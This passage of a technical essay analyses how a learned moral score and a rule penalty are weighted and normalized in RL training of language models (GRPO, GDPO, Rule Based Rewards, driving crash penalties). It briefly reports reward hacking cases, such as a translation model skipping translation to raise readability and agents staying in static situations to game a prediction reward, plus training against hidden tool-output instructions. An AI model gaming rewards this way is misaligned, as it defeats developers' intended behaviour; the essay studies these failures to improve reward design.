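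An intuitive range seems even less reliable for a learned moral score. Someone comparing apartments knows roughly what rents are normal, but few people know how far apart a neural network's scores normally are. A designer who sets c = 2 because the rule feels moderately important is in effect using direct ratings, the method that did worst in the 1995 experiments. It would be better to show the designer pairs of responses with known score gaps and ask which violations those gaps should justify.

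*Add or Multiply?*, a tutorial on ranking with several criteria, proposes multiplying the criteria to avoid the problem. In a weighted sum, the analyst's choice of normalization can change the ranking considerably, while multiplication requires no normalization. A violation might then halve a response's moral score, whatever the units. But halving only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, which a Bradley–Terry score lacks. If the score were −1, the violation would raise it to −0.5.

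### The best response and the trained policy

A perfect optimizer always finds the response with the highest total, so its choice depends only on the exchange rate. The choice stays the same however widely the losing responses vary, and it stays the same if a developer multiplies both S and c by 3. On any one prompt, a violation wins if ΔS exceeds c, and the spread of ΔS affects how often this happens across many prompts.

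Trained policies behave differently, partly because of the term that trainers subtract to keep a policy near its starting point. That term is a temperature, τ, times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. For two responses, the policy that does best under this objective has

odds of violating = starting odds × exp((ΔS − c)/τ)

To derive this, let q be the probability of the violating response. As q increases, the expected total changes at a rate of ΔS − c, and the subtracted term changes at a rate of τ times the difference between the new and starting log-odds of violating. The two rates are equal at the best value of q, which gives the formula.

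In the clinic example, ΔS is 0.9 and c is 2. At τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of disclosing by exp(−1.1), or about 0.33. If a policy could only disclose or help without disclosing, and it disclosed half the time before training, it would still disclose 25% of the time afterward, while a perfect optimizer would never disclose. At τ = 10, the policy would disclose 47% of the time, and at τ = 0.25, about 1.2%.

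The overall size of the numbers now matters too. If a developer triples both S and c and leaves τ at 1, the exponent becomes −3.3 and disclosure falls from 25% to about 3.6%. The exchange rate between moral score and violations stays the same, but the blended objective has grown relative to the term that holds the policy near its start. If only the moral scores triple, the exponent becomes +0.7, and training doubles the odds of disclosing.

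The next table again uses the normally distributed score advantages from the start of the section, with c = 2. The last column is the average violation rate of a policy that starts at 50% on every prompt and trains with τ = 1.

| σ | Perfect optimizer | Policy with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 22% |
| 4 | 30.9% | 32% |

When the score advantages are small, most of this policy's violations happen because it stays close to its starting behavior. When they are large, the policy makes nearly the same choices as a perfect optimizer, and the blended objective favors most of its violations.

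The formula gives the endpoint of training, which a real run may not reach. Before that point, the scores of responses that will eventually lose also affect the policy. Suppose the scorer gives refusing −2.0 and lecturing −5.5, instead of −0.4 and −1.1. The two best responses keep their scores, and at c = 2 helping without disclosing still beats disclosing by 1.1. But the group mean falls from −0.2 to −1.7, so disclosure, whose total is still −0.2, is now well above the mean. Its GRPO advantage rises from zero to about 0.6, and training makes disclosure more likely.

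This should reverse if training continues. As refusals and lectures become rare, the group mean rises, and disclosure eventually falls below it. A developer who stops training before then could get a policy that discloses more often than at the start, even though the objective ranks disclosure second.

*CorrGRPO* offers some evidence that normalization can change behavior even when the reward weights stay the same. In one experiment, AI agents used tools to complete tasks, and the tools' output contained hidden instructions meant to divert them. An agent earned 1 point for completing the user's task and 1 for resisting those instructions. CorrGRPO replaces the standard deviation in GRPO's formula with a number based on the correlations between the rewards. This multiplies every advantage within a group by the same positive factor, so it preserves their order and relative sizes but changes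 how strongly each group affects the policy compared with other groups.

Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters completed 65% of the attack-free tasks on a separate benchmark. It completed 30% after ordinary GRPO and 60% after CorrGRPO. For the other two models, the gaps between the methods were smaller, at 4 and 10 percentage points. Both methods used the same reward weights, so the weights can't explain the difference, though some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs. Neither reward was a moral score.

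### Would a larger penalty solve the problem?

For a fixed scorer and a fixed set of options, scale and weight affect choices in the same way, so a designer can fix any imbalance by raising c. Multiplying every score by 4 leads to the same choices as dividing the penalty by 4, so multiplying the penalty by 4 restores the original choices.

In practice, the options rarely stay fixed, because a policy produces different responses as it learns and users bring new kinds of prompts. Developers may also retrain the scorer. Even at a single moment, different prompts may need different penalties. Suppose σ is 1 for half the prompts and 4 for the other half. With c = 2, violations win on 2.3% of the first half and 30.9% of the second. Raising c to 8 lowers the rate in the second half to 2.3% but effectively bans violations in the first. This may be what the designer wants if the larger gaps in the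 second half reflect arbitrary units. If they reflect stronger moral reasons, the original difference between the two halves was appropriate.

A designer could choose a penalty c so large that a response that violates the rule never outscores one that complies. But many acceptable responses carry some risk of being counted as violations. The assistant may not know whether the person writing is the patient, or the violation detector may wrongly flag a harmless answer. If a response has moral score S and probability r of being counted as a violation, its expected total is S − cr.

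In the clinic example, helping without disclosing scores 1.3 points more than refusing. Suppose the detector wrongly flags the helpful answer 2% of the time and never flags a refusal. Refusing has the higher expected total once c exceeds 65. If the detector wrongly flags the helpful answer 10% of the time, that threshold falls to 13. At c = 100, one percentage point of flag risk offsets a full point of moral score. The scorer can still decide between responses with the same risk, but otherwise the blended objective mostly selects the response least likely to be flagged.

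A very large penalty can also hide moral differences between responses that carry no risk. With c = 100, the totals for the clinic's four drafts are −98.2, 0.9, −0.4 and −1.1. GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which is now about 42, almost entirely because of the one violation. Helping without disclosing gets an advantage of 0.60 and lecturing the relative gets 0.56, so training encourages both almost equally. With c = 2, lecturing had an advantage of −1.3.

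*Decomposer* scores music programs rather than moral choices, but it uses a rule that no score can offset. Each program gets one score from 0 to 1 for reproducing the music and another for readability, which is the share of 12 yes-or-no checks that a language model judges it to pass. If the program fails to run, a fixed negative number replaces both scores. All failing programs therefore get the same result, below any program that runs, however readable they are. When the researchers skipped an initial stage of training on examples, the model learned to write short lists of notes that ran but captured almost none of the music. They attribute this to the rarity of working programs early in training. They did not test other penalty sizes, but this is the kind of result one would expect when avoiding a penalty is much easier than getting a good score.

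## What happened when rule weights were set by hand, and when they were fitted to the scorer?

A developer can pick a rule's weight by judgment or compute it from the outputs of the scorer the rule will be combined with. Mu and colleagues tried both when they built Rule Based Rewards, a method for training chat models to answer safe requests and refuse unsafe ones without lecturing. It is the closest documented case to S − cV, although its learned score measures helpfulness rather than morality.

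### How the fitting works

The total reward for a response is

R = H + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

H is the learned helpfulness score. Each φ is a feature, a number from 0 to 1 that a grader (another language model) assigns to the response, and each w is that feature's weight. Most features are the probability that a simple statement is true, such as "the response contains judgmental language". Five others are the probabilities that the response as a whole is ideal, acceptable with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, or disallowed. Mu and colleagues used 20 features for requests that call for a flat refusal, 23 for requests that call for a gentler one (mostly about self-harm), and 18 for requests the model should answer. S − cV has only one feature, V, with a weight of −c.

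To fit the weights, the researchers needed responses of known quality, so they had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response that complies. The rules already determine how the four should rank, so nobody had to rate them. People labeled only 518 other responses, which the researchers used to improve the grader's instructions.

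The fitting then minimizes a hinge loss, which for each pair of responses is

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero if the better response leads by at least 1 point, and otherwise it equals the shortfall from that 1-point lead. Fitting changes only the rule weights, not the helpfulness scores. If the reward model scores the worse response 3 points higher, the rule features have to favor the better response by 4 points to bring the loss to zero. The fitted weights are therefore in the same units as that reward model's scores. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per request type were enough for a low error rate.

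In the clinic example, disclosing the test result gets a score 0.9 higher than helping without disclosing, so the loss on that pair is zero once c reaches 1.9. If a new scorer tripled every score, the gap would be 2.7, and refitting would push c toward 3.7.

The correction is incomplete because the required lead stays at 1 point and Mu and colleagues used weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero. In a simplified case with one penalty, c, every pair compares a violation with a compliant response, and ΔS is again normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. As c increases, the average hinge loss falls at a rate equal to the share of pairs that still miss the 1-point lead. At their setting of 0.05, the weight decay term rises at a rate of 0.05c. The fitted value of c is the one at which the two rates are equal.

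| σ | Fitted penalty | Pairs where the violation wins | Same, with c kept at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 15% | 29% |

When the spread of the scores quadruples, the fitted penalty only about doubles. Refitting halves the violation rate compared with leaving c unchanged, but doesn't bring it back to 1.3%. Mu and colleagues chose the largest weight decay that didn't increase errors on held-out data. A developer who repeated that step for the new scorer would probably choose a smaller weight decay and get the violation rate closer to 1.3%.

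The fitted penalties also depend on what the ranked pairs contain. In this dataset the rules always determine which response is better, so it has no pairs in which a high learned score justifies breaking a rule. Without weight decay, any penalty large enough to decide every comparison would fit perfectly, even a penalty of a million. A designer who wants moral reasons to occasionally outweigh a rule would have to add pairs in which the response that breaks the rule ranks higher.

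### The same weights, ten times larger

Mu and colleagues also set weights by hand for comparison. They used only the five overall classes and gave them equally spaced values: 1 for an ideal response, 1/3 for one with flaws of style, −1/3 for an unacceptable or an illogical one, and −1 for one with disallowed content. They trained one model with these weights and another with the same weights multiplied by 10. The table also includes the fitted weights and two related runs.

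| Rule term | Ideal refusal style | No unsafe content | No refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| Hand-set, ×1 | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% |
| Hand-set, ×10 | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Fitted, without the helpfulness score on safety prompts | 74.4% | 94.1% | 91.3% |

The appendix table with these figures appears to have the headings of its last two measures swapped for these rows. As printed, the hand-set weights would produce fewer refusals of safe requests than the fitted ones. According to the paper's main text, however, hand-set weights generally cause more such refusals but can make the model safer. The figures above follow the main text.

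Multiplying the weights by 10 raised the rate of ideal refusal style from 2.9% to 67.5%, far beyond the reported standard errors of about 1 to 2 points. The ratios between the weights stayed the same, so the relative importance of the rules cannot explain the change. The natural explanation is that the rule term grew relative to the helpfulness score.

The ×1 weights still raised the share of responses without unsafe content by 7 percentage points compared with the run that had no rule term, but they did almost nothing for style. Before reinforcement learning, the model had been trained on examples of ideal answers, and 56.2% of its refusals were in the ideal style. Training on helpfulness alone then reduced this to zero. With the ×1 weights, a refusal with a minor style flaw scored only 2/3 of a point less than an ideal one, while a response with disallowed content scored 2 points less.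 The same weights could therefore reduce unsafe content but barely affect style if the helpfulness score often favored the flawed refusal by more than 2/3 of a point.

Refusals of safe requests were more common with both sets of hand-set weights than with the fitted ones. This is harder to explain, because the rules also penalize refusing a safe request. The two hand-set runs differed by 2.6 points on this measure, which is small enough to be noise.

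The comparison between hand-set and fitted weights is less controlled than the one between ×1 and ×10. The fitted runs used 18 to 23 features, with weights that varied by type of request, while the hand-set runs used five classes and the same weights throughout, so some of the advantage of fitting may come from the extra detail. Mu and colleagues also tried only two multipliers, and a value of 3 or 5 might have done as well as the fitted weights.

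The last run in the table removed the helpfulness score from the prompts used for safety training and kept only the rules. The results barely changed, which suggests that the fitted rule term was already deciding most outcomes on those prompts, as one would expect from weights fitted to make the rules override the helpfulness score. That suits a policy of refusing to write malware, but it would be a poor result for a designer who wanted the learned score to keep some influence.

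The same grader supplied both the training features and these measurements, so the two may share errors. Mu and colleagues therefore had researchers judge responses from their largest models without knowing which model wrote them. The model with fitted rules avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and avoided refusing safe requests in 97.0%. On these measures, a model trained on human safety ratings scored 100% and 84.7%, and one trained only for helpfulness scored 93.6% and 98.1%.

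### Does the fitting work for other reward models?

Mu and colleagues also added the rule term to two reward models with different faults. One had learned from human safety ratings, which made up only about 1% of its data. Its first version produced a chat model that refused every safe request in the evaluation, because the ratings contained too few examples of bad refusals. The researchers added more of these examples and retrained the reward model, but the resulting chat model was still overcautious. The other reward model had learned from outdated safety data.

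The next table uses the F1 score, which combines the rate of safe responses and the rate of answered safe requests into one number. The score is the same whichever column holds which rate, which is useful here because the rows for the outdated-data model, unlike the others, match the text only with the headings as printed.

| Reward model | F1 without rules | F1 with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 89.9% | 94.1% |
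| With human safety ratings | 85.7% | 93.9% |
| With outdated safety data | 87.7% | 94.2% |

The three start up to 4 points apart and end within 0.3 points of each other, as one would expect if the weights compensated for differences in how the reward models score. The paper implies that the researchers refitted the weights each time, since its procedure requires the reward model as an input, but it doesn't state this outright. They report no run that put the old weights on a new reward model, so the work doesn't show how much harm skipping the refit would do, which matters whenever developers update a scorer.

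The first row also changes more than the rule term, because the model with rules was trained on extra examples and prompts. In the other two rows, the runs with and without rules used the same examples and prompt sets. Even there, adding the rules did not improve every measure. For the model with human safety ratings, refusals of safe requests fell from 24.7% to 8.3%, but so did safe responses, from 99.3% to 96.2%, and ideal style, from 93.8% to 83.5%.

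*AutoRule* (2025), a later method, skips the fitting. It checks each response against a list of rules and adds the share of rules satisfied to the reward model's score, without a weight. The rule term can therefore change the total by at most 1 point. With 20 rules, breaking one would lower the total by 0.05, however far apart the reward model's scores are.

In robotics, a fixed term failed when it was not rescaled. In *Text2Touch* (2025), a language model writes the reward function for a robot hand that manipulates objects by touch. An earlier method, Eureka, added the same success bonus to every function the language model wrote, but the functions varied so widely in scale that a single bonus could hamper learning. *Text2Touch* instead gives the language model the bonus, and a penalty for ending an attempt early, as variables to scale within its formula. Without this change, no reward function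 written by a language model led to success in the paper's experiments. This method relies on the language model to choose the scaling, whereas Mu and colleagues used ranked examples.

### A fixed deduction for immoral acts

A learned moral judgment did enter the formula in the text-adventure experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, which date from 2021 and used much smaller models than current ones. If Q is the total of game points the agent expected to earn after an action, their penalty changed it to

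Q′ = Q − 10 if f > 0.39, and Q′ = Q otherwise

where f is a trained classifier's score for how immoral the action is.

The agent chose actions at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q′). Subtracting 10 therefore made a flagged action exp(10), or about 22,000, times less likely to be chosen than an unflagged one that had the same value before the deduction. If the classifier flagged every available action, the deductions canceled out and the agent chose as if there were no penalty.

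The same arithmetic may explain why subtracting 10 times the raw score, with no threshold, worked less well. Suppose the classifier gives two harmless actions scores of 0.05 and 0.30. The threshold leaves both values unchanged. Without it, the second action loses 2.5 points more than the first, which makes the first about 12 times as likely as the second even though both are harmless.

The researchers fitted the threshold to the scorer but not the penalty. They chose a threshold of 0.39 because it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless actions in a set of test scenes. When they replaced the classifier with a scorer for how pleasant a situation is, which uses a different scale, they moved the threshold to −1.92 to get the same 10%. Matching the rate of false flags let them set a threshold for each scorer without converting between scales. The penalty was 10 in every experiment of this kind, across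 25 games, so the results don't show how its size affects behavior.

The penalty reduced the immorality measure by 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which its tables contradict. The text also claims an improvement in 23 of the 25 games, but the tables show 22.) Average progress through the games fell only from 3.68% to 3.64%, but agents that complete less than 4% of a game have little progress to lose. The conflict between earning rewards and acting morally could be sharper for a more capable agent, because 17.2% of the rewarded actions in expert playthroughs were immoral.

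The choice of scorer also changed which wrongs the agent avoided. Overall immorality was higher with the pleasantness scorer, at 2.44, but immorality from the gravest acts, such as killing or torture, was lower, at 0.040 compared with 0.054. The pleasantness scorer was worse than the other at distinguishing immoral actions from harmless ones, so comparing the two on accuracy alone would have missed its advantage on the gravest acts.

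### What published crash penalties imply

In self-driving research, a hand-set penalty can be far from what its designers would accept. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from published studies that trained cars by reinforcement learning. For nine of these functions, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher total.

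To test the other two, they asked how often a car could crash before the reward function preferred to leave it parked. Suppose a function pays 1 point per kilometer on a 10-kilometer trip, pays nothing for staying parked and deducts 20 for a crash. A completed trip earns 10 points, and a crash halfway earns 5 − 20 = −15. If a fraction p of trips succeed, driving and staying parked are equally good when

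10p − 15(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 0.6, or 1.5 completed trips for every crash. The car then covers 15 kilometers on completed trips and 5 on the failed one, so a crash every 20 kilometers is acceptable under the function. Anyone who saw that crash rate would reject the penalty, though it is worth two full trips and may look severe in the formula. The penalty would have to be 500,000 points to require at least 500,000 kilometers between crashes.

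Even the strictest of the nine functions would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation gives the crash rates the functions would allow, not how often any trained car crashed, and it ignores discounting, which nearly all of the studies used in training.

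One practical reason to keep crash penalties small is that a car that drives badly will crash often, so a large penalty may teach it to stay parked. Knox and colleagues answer that developers can start with a better driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it in stages to its proper value. The second approach requires someone to decide what the proper value is, which the usual process does not. All eight research teams that described their process had written a weighted sum and adjusted it by trial and error until the trained car behaved well enough. Weights chosen this way may suit only the learning algorithm and length of training used during the adjustment. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving research paid too little attention to designing rewards.

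The same test applies to the clinic's assistant. Helping scores 1.3 points more than refusing, so with c = 2 the objective ranks helping above refusing unless the chance of accidentally revealing the result is above 65%. A designer can judge the penalty better from that threshold than from the number 2 and, if 65% is too high, can calculate c from the risk they would accept. For a limit of 5%, c would have to be 26.

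### Equal weights, unequal influence

*Two is better than one* trained a small language model on mathematics problems using two rewards. Each had a written weight of 0.5, but one dominated the other. One reward was the share of the model's sampled answers that agreed with the answer being scored. The other was self-certainty, which is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words. The agreement reward also included a small bonus for correct formatting.

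The researchers compared two ways of combining the self-certainty and agreement rewards. In one run, they added the raw rewards and then z-scored the sum within each group. In the other, they z-scored each reward before adding, as *GDPO* does. They measured how strongly each reward pushed on the probability of every word the model wrote. With raw rewards, the push from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as strong as the push from agreement throughout training, but the two were similar when each reward was z-scored first.

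On a set of school mathematics problems, the model trained on the raw sum peaked at 69.4% accuracy and fell to 46.5% by step 280. The other model peaked at 73.0% and was still at 67.2% by that step. The decline makes sense because a model trained on self-certainty alone learned to repeat a short, confident template that never reached an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. The agreement reward gives nothing to a response without a readable answer, so it should discourage the template, but it had very little influence in the raw sum.

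All other settings were the same in the two runs, so this is stronger evidence about scale than the comparison between hand-set and fitted rules. But it is only one pair of runs on one small model, and neither reward was a moral score or a rule penalty. The researchers also didn't try other written weights. If they had measured the spreads first, they could have made much of the same correction by hand by lowering the weight on self-certainty, though it would have worked only while the spreads stayed the same.

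## What does z-scoring each term do to the trade-off?

Unlike a weight set by hand, z-scoring during training adjusts to changes in each term's spread, because the trainer recomputes the term's mean and standard deviation for every group of responses. But it also replaces the designer's chosen trade-off between the terms with one that varies from prompt to prompt.

### Adding first or normalizing first

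Standard GRPO adds the terms and then z-scores the total. This subtracts the same number from every total in the group and divides by the same positive number, so the exchange rate within the group stays at c. The division does change how much a gap counts in one group relative to another, so a gap of 0.1 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 3 in a group with a standard deviation of 3. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that GRPO's average update therefore generally differs from the one the original objective would produce.

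*GDPO*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, reverses the order. It z-scores each term within the group and then adds the results:

advantage = z(S) + z(−cV)

A last step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, which keeps updates from growing as designers add terms and doesn't change the order of responses within a group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed the same sum of z-scores without the batch step.

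The next table applies this to the clinic's four drafts, using population standard deviations (which divide by four). The sums come from unrounded values.

| Response | z-scored moral score | z-scored penalty | Sum | Raw total at c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the result | 1.33 | −1.73 | −0.40 | −0.2 |
| Help without disclosing | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Refuse | −0.62 | 0.58 | −0.05 | −0.4 |
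| Lecture the relative | −1.24 | 0.58 | −0.67 | −1.1 |

Disclosure falls from second place to third. Its advantage under standard GRPO was zero, and now it is negative, so training discourages it.

Suppose a retrained scorer multiplies every moral score by 2.5. Disclosure would then win in the raw sum with c = 2, but the z-scores would not change. Ichihara and colleagues prove the general result: multiplying any term by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change how responses rank by their z-scores. This is useful when the units of a learned moral score are arbitrary.

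The usual argument for normalizing each reward before adding them is that adding first loses information. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two responses with the same total reward, however different their individual rewards. Normalizing each reward first usually separates them. But the designer may have intended equal totals. With c = 2, a draft that discloses and scores 2.9 ties with one that complies and scores 0.9. If the designer chose that exchange rate deliberately, GRPO loses no information by treating the two drafts as equal.

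### Why the designer's penalty cancels

Suppose a fraction p of the responses in a group break the rule. The penalty term is −c for those responses and 0 for the others, so its standard deviation is c√(p(1 − p)). Z-scoring divides the gap between complying and violating, which is c, by that standard deviation:

c / (c√(p(1 − p))) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

The gap depends only on how many responses in the group break the rule, not on c. A developer who saw too many violations and raised c from 2 to 20 would therefore get the same training signal, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

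| Share of the group breaking the rule | Gap between complying and violating, in z-scores |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.3 |
| 1% | 10 |

The formula is symmetric, so the gap is also 10 when 99% of the group breaks the rule. In that case, the rare compliant response gets a very large boost.

Groups are often too small to have a 1% violation rate. If exactly one response out of G breaks the rule, the gap between its z-scored penalty and the others' is G/√(G − 1), which is 2.3 in a group of four, 3.0 in a group of eight and 5.7 in a group of 32. Engineers often choose the group size to fit the available compute, but with per-term z-scoring, group size also changes how heavily a lone violation counts.

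Designers can still set priorities by multiplying the terms by weights after z-scoring them, as *GDPO* does. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* also applies its multiplier for each prompt after standardization, because dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. A weight of 2 on the z-scored penalty doubles the gap between responses that violate the rule and those that don't, so offsetting a violation takes twice as many standard deviations of moral score. But the number of points in a standard deviation still varies by group.

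### How many points now offset a violation

To express the gap in points of moral score, multiply it by the standard deviation of the moral scores in the group, σ_S. With equal weights, the exchange rate becomes

σ_S / √(p(1 − p))

For the clinic's four drafts, z-scoring each term has the same effect as raising c from 2 to about 2.6 (1.12 × 2.31), which is why disclosure drops below refusing.

The exchange rate can be far from 2.6 in other groups. Suppose two drafts disclose the result and score 0.92, while two others help without disclosing and score 0.90. The standard deviation of the moral scores is 0.01 and half the drafts break the rule, so the exchange rate is 0.02. A gap of 0.02, which means raters are almost evenly split, therefore offsets a violation. All four drafts get an advantage of zero, so training does not discourage disclosure. In the raw sum with c = 2, the drafts that disclose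 would score 1.98 points lower than the others.

Conversely, z-scoring can make a strong moral reason count for too little. Suppose the person asking is a paramedic treating the unconscious patient, and the scorer gives disclosure 10 while the other three drafts keep their scores. In the raw sum, disclosing wins by 8 to 0.9. After z-scoring, the exchange rate rises to 10.3 because the high score widens the spread. Disclosing now gets −0.02, while helping without disclosing gets 0.25.

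Even a moral score of 1,000 would not give disclosure a positive advantage. In a group of four, one value can be at most √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations above the mean, and the rule term for a lone violation is exactly that far below its own mean. For any group size, if the two z-scored terms have equal weights, a response that is the only one to break the rule can't get a positive advantage, whatever its moral score.

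A related limit applies to groups with several violations. Let r be the correlation between the moral scores and V within the group. On average, responses that comply lead those that violate by

(1 − r)/√(p(1 − p))

A correlation can't be more than 1, so this lead is never negative. If several responses break the rule, one of them can still score highest, but violations can't have the higher average. The raw sum has no such limit, and a designer who adopts equal-weight z-scoring to make a rule and a moral score count equally may not realize that it imposes one.

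### Groups with little or nothing to compare

If every response in a group complies, or every response breaks the rule, the penalty term has no spread and its z-score is zero throughout. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group for a reward with two possible values:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Here p is the rate across all the responses the policy could produce. If a policy breaks the rule 95% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight will contain only violations. In those groups, only the moral score affects training, so training encourages the violations that score highest. Standard GRPO has the same problem.

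*Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a model to answer questions about driving scenes. Over 500 steps, the average reward rose from −2.75 to 2.75, but by the end no group of eight answers had any spread in reward. Some groups were all correct and others all wrong, so the model could learn nothing further from them.

Nearly identical scores cause a different failure. If four compliant drafts score 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92, z-scoring turns those into −1, −1, 1 and 1, just as it would for scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3. If the 0.02 gap is only noise in the scorer, training gives that noise as much weight as a real moral difference. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in normalized updates has a lower bound inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound if nothing else changes.

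That proof concerns the normalized total in standard GRPO, where one violation can limit the problem. If one of the four drafts had broken the rule at c = 2, the totals would have a standard deviation of almost 0.9, and a gap of 0.02 would stay small after normalization. Per-term z-scoring divides the moral score by its own standard deviation, so it scales the noise up to a standard deviation of 1 even in a group with violations. Using statistics tracked over many groups, or fixed in advance, would not amplify the noise this way.

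*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) credits the tiny constant in the denominator with stabilizing rewards that barely vary. The constant helps when all the values are identical, but it is typically one millionth, which has almost no effect on a standard deviation of 0.01. At that standard deviation, a constant of 0.5 would shrink an advantage of 1 to about 0.02, but its effect would again depend on the scorer's units.

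*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how damaging a stretched signal can be. Wang, an independent researcher, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text environment. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and a separate reward for improving its predictions of what it would observe next. The prediction reward could change an episode's total by at most 0.1 points. But when every attempt in a group failed, it could account for most of the remaining differences in reward, and dividing by the standard deviation stretched those differences to a standard deviation of about 1.

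Training collapsed at all three coefficients Wang tried for the prediction reward (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1), with final success rates of 0% or 1%. The agents had learned to stay in situations where almost nothing changed, which made their predictions nearly perfect. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought success back to about the level of agents trained without the prediction reward. These experiments used standard GRPO, so a term's coefficient can cancel there too if that term supplies nearly all the spread in a group's rewards.

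Another option is to skip such groups. *LightningRL* (2026) describes training models to write several words at once, with rewards for correct answers and for speed. Hu, Jin and colleagues found that when every answer in a group is wrong, the speed reward dominates and the model often exploits it. They therefore keep a prompt only if at least one answer is correct and the speeds differ by at least a set amount. If the clinic's developers did the same, they would drop every prompt for which all the drafts disclosed the result. Training would then no longer reward the best-sounding disclosure, but the assistant would learn nothing from those prompts until it happened to write a compliant draft.

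### Does z-scoring each term improve training?

The clearest case for z-scoring each term comes from a translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, who trained models with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With standard GRPO, a Llama model learned to improve its readability score by not translating. When asked for Chinese, it produced text in another language 68.7% of the time, compared with 14.7% before training. With MO-GRPO, which z-scores each reward separately, the rate was 5.6%.

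Ichihara and colleagues then tried a rule penalty, subtracting 10 from the readability reward for any output that a language detector did not identify as Chinese. This is unusually close to S − cV, though the score measures readability, not morality. The next table also shows how often GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, preferred the trained model's translation to the original model's.

| Method | Not Chinese, no penalty | Not Chinese, with penalty | Preferred, no penalty | Preferred, with penalty |
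|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% | 71.7% | 74.0% |

A large enough penalty closed most of the gap between the methods. This supports z-scoring as a safeguard against scale problems nobody has noticed, but suggests that it adds much less once the right rule is in place with a large weight. The penalty also didn't cancel out in MO-GRPO, at least relative to readability, because the two were combined into a single term before z-scoring. A designer who wants to preserve the exchange rate between two terms can combine them in the same way.

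Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs. The reward for correct calls ran from −3 to 3, and the reward for following the required format was 0 or 1. They averaged their results over five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Method | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.7% | 17.9% |
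| GRPO | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0% | 29.3% |
| GDPO | 80.7% | 32.8% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both format and accuracy. For a model with 3 billion parameters, it raised the rate of correctly formatted responses only from 81.6% to 82.2% and accuracy from 39.2% to 40.9%.

Scale mismatch alone can't explain why one version of GRPO reached 76.3% and the other 0%. The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, but both versions add the same rewards, so correctness outweighs format by the same amount within any given group.

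Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each group counts. Suppose all four responses in one group have the same correctness score, but only two have the right format. In another group, all four have the same format, but two get 3 for correctness and two get −3. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.5 in the first group and ±3 in the second. With it, they are ±1 in both. The division strengthens the format signal in groups where correctness is tied. It also changes the size of every update. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that this division works like an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where learning is smoother.

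Neither effect fully explains why the rate of correct formatting fell below its starting point of 4.7%. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. Removing the same division rescued Wang's agents, so whether removing it helps depends on which reward varies within the low-spread groups and whether that reward is worth learning.

Later comparisons of GDPO with GRPO are mixed. Chen and colleagues report that GDPO improved accuracy on visual questions by about 2%. In *CorrGRPO*, models of four sizes learned to write code from seven weighted rewards. Compared with GRPO, GDPO changed the average share of problems solved by −0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, while the CorrGRPO method raised it by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

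CorrGRPO keeps the designer's exchange rate because it changes only GRPO's denominator. In the clinic example, the denominator is 0.68 instead of 0.72, and disclosure still has an advantage of zero. If the scorer's outputs were 2.5 times as large, disclosure would win under CorrGRPO, as it does in the raw sum. One weakness of CorrGRPO is that advantages can become extremely large when the rule and the moral score rank responses in almost opposite orders, because the correlation between the terms is then close to −1 and the denominator approaches zero.

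### Lower weights and conditioned rewards

In mathematics, Liu and colleagues found that moderate cuts to a reward's weight had little effect. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of answers over the limit on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, changed by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit.

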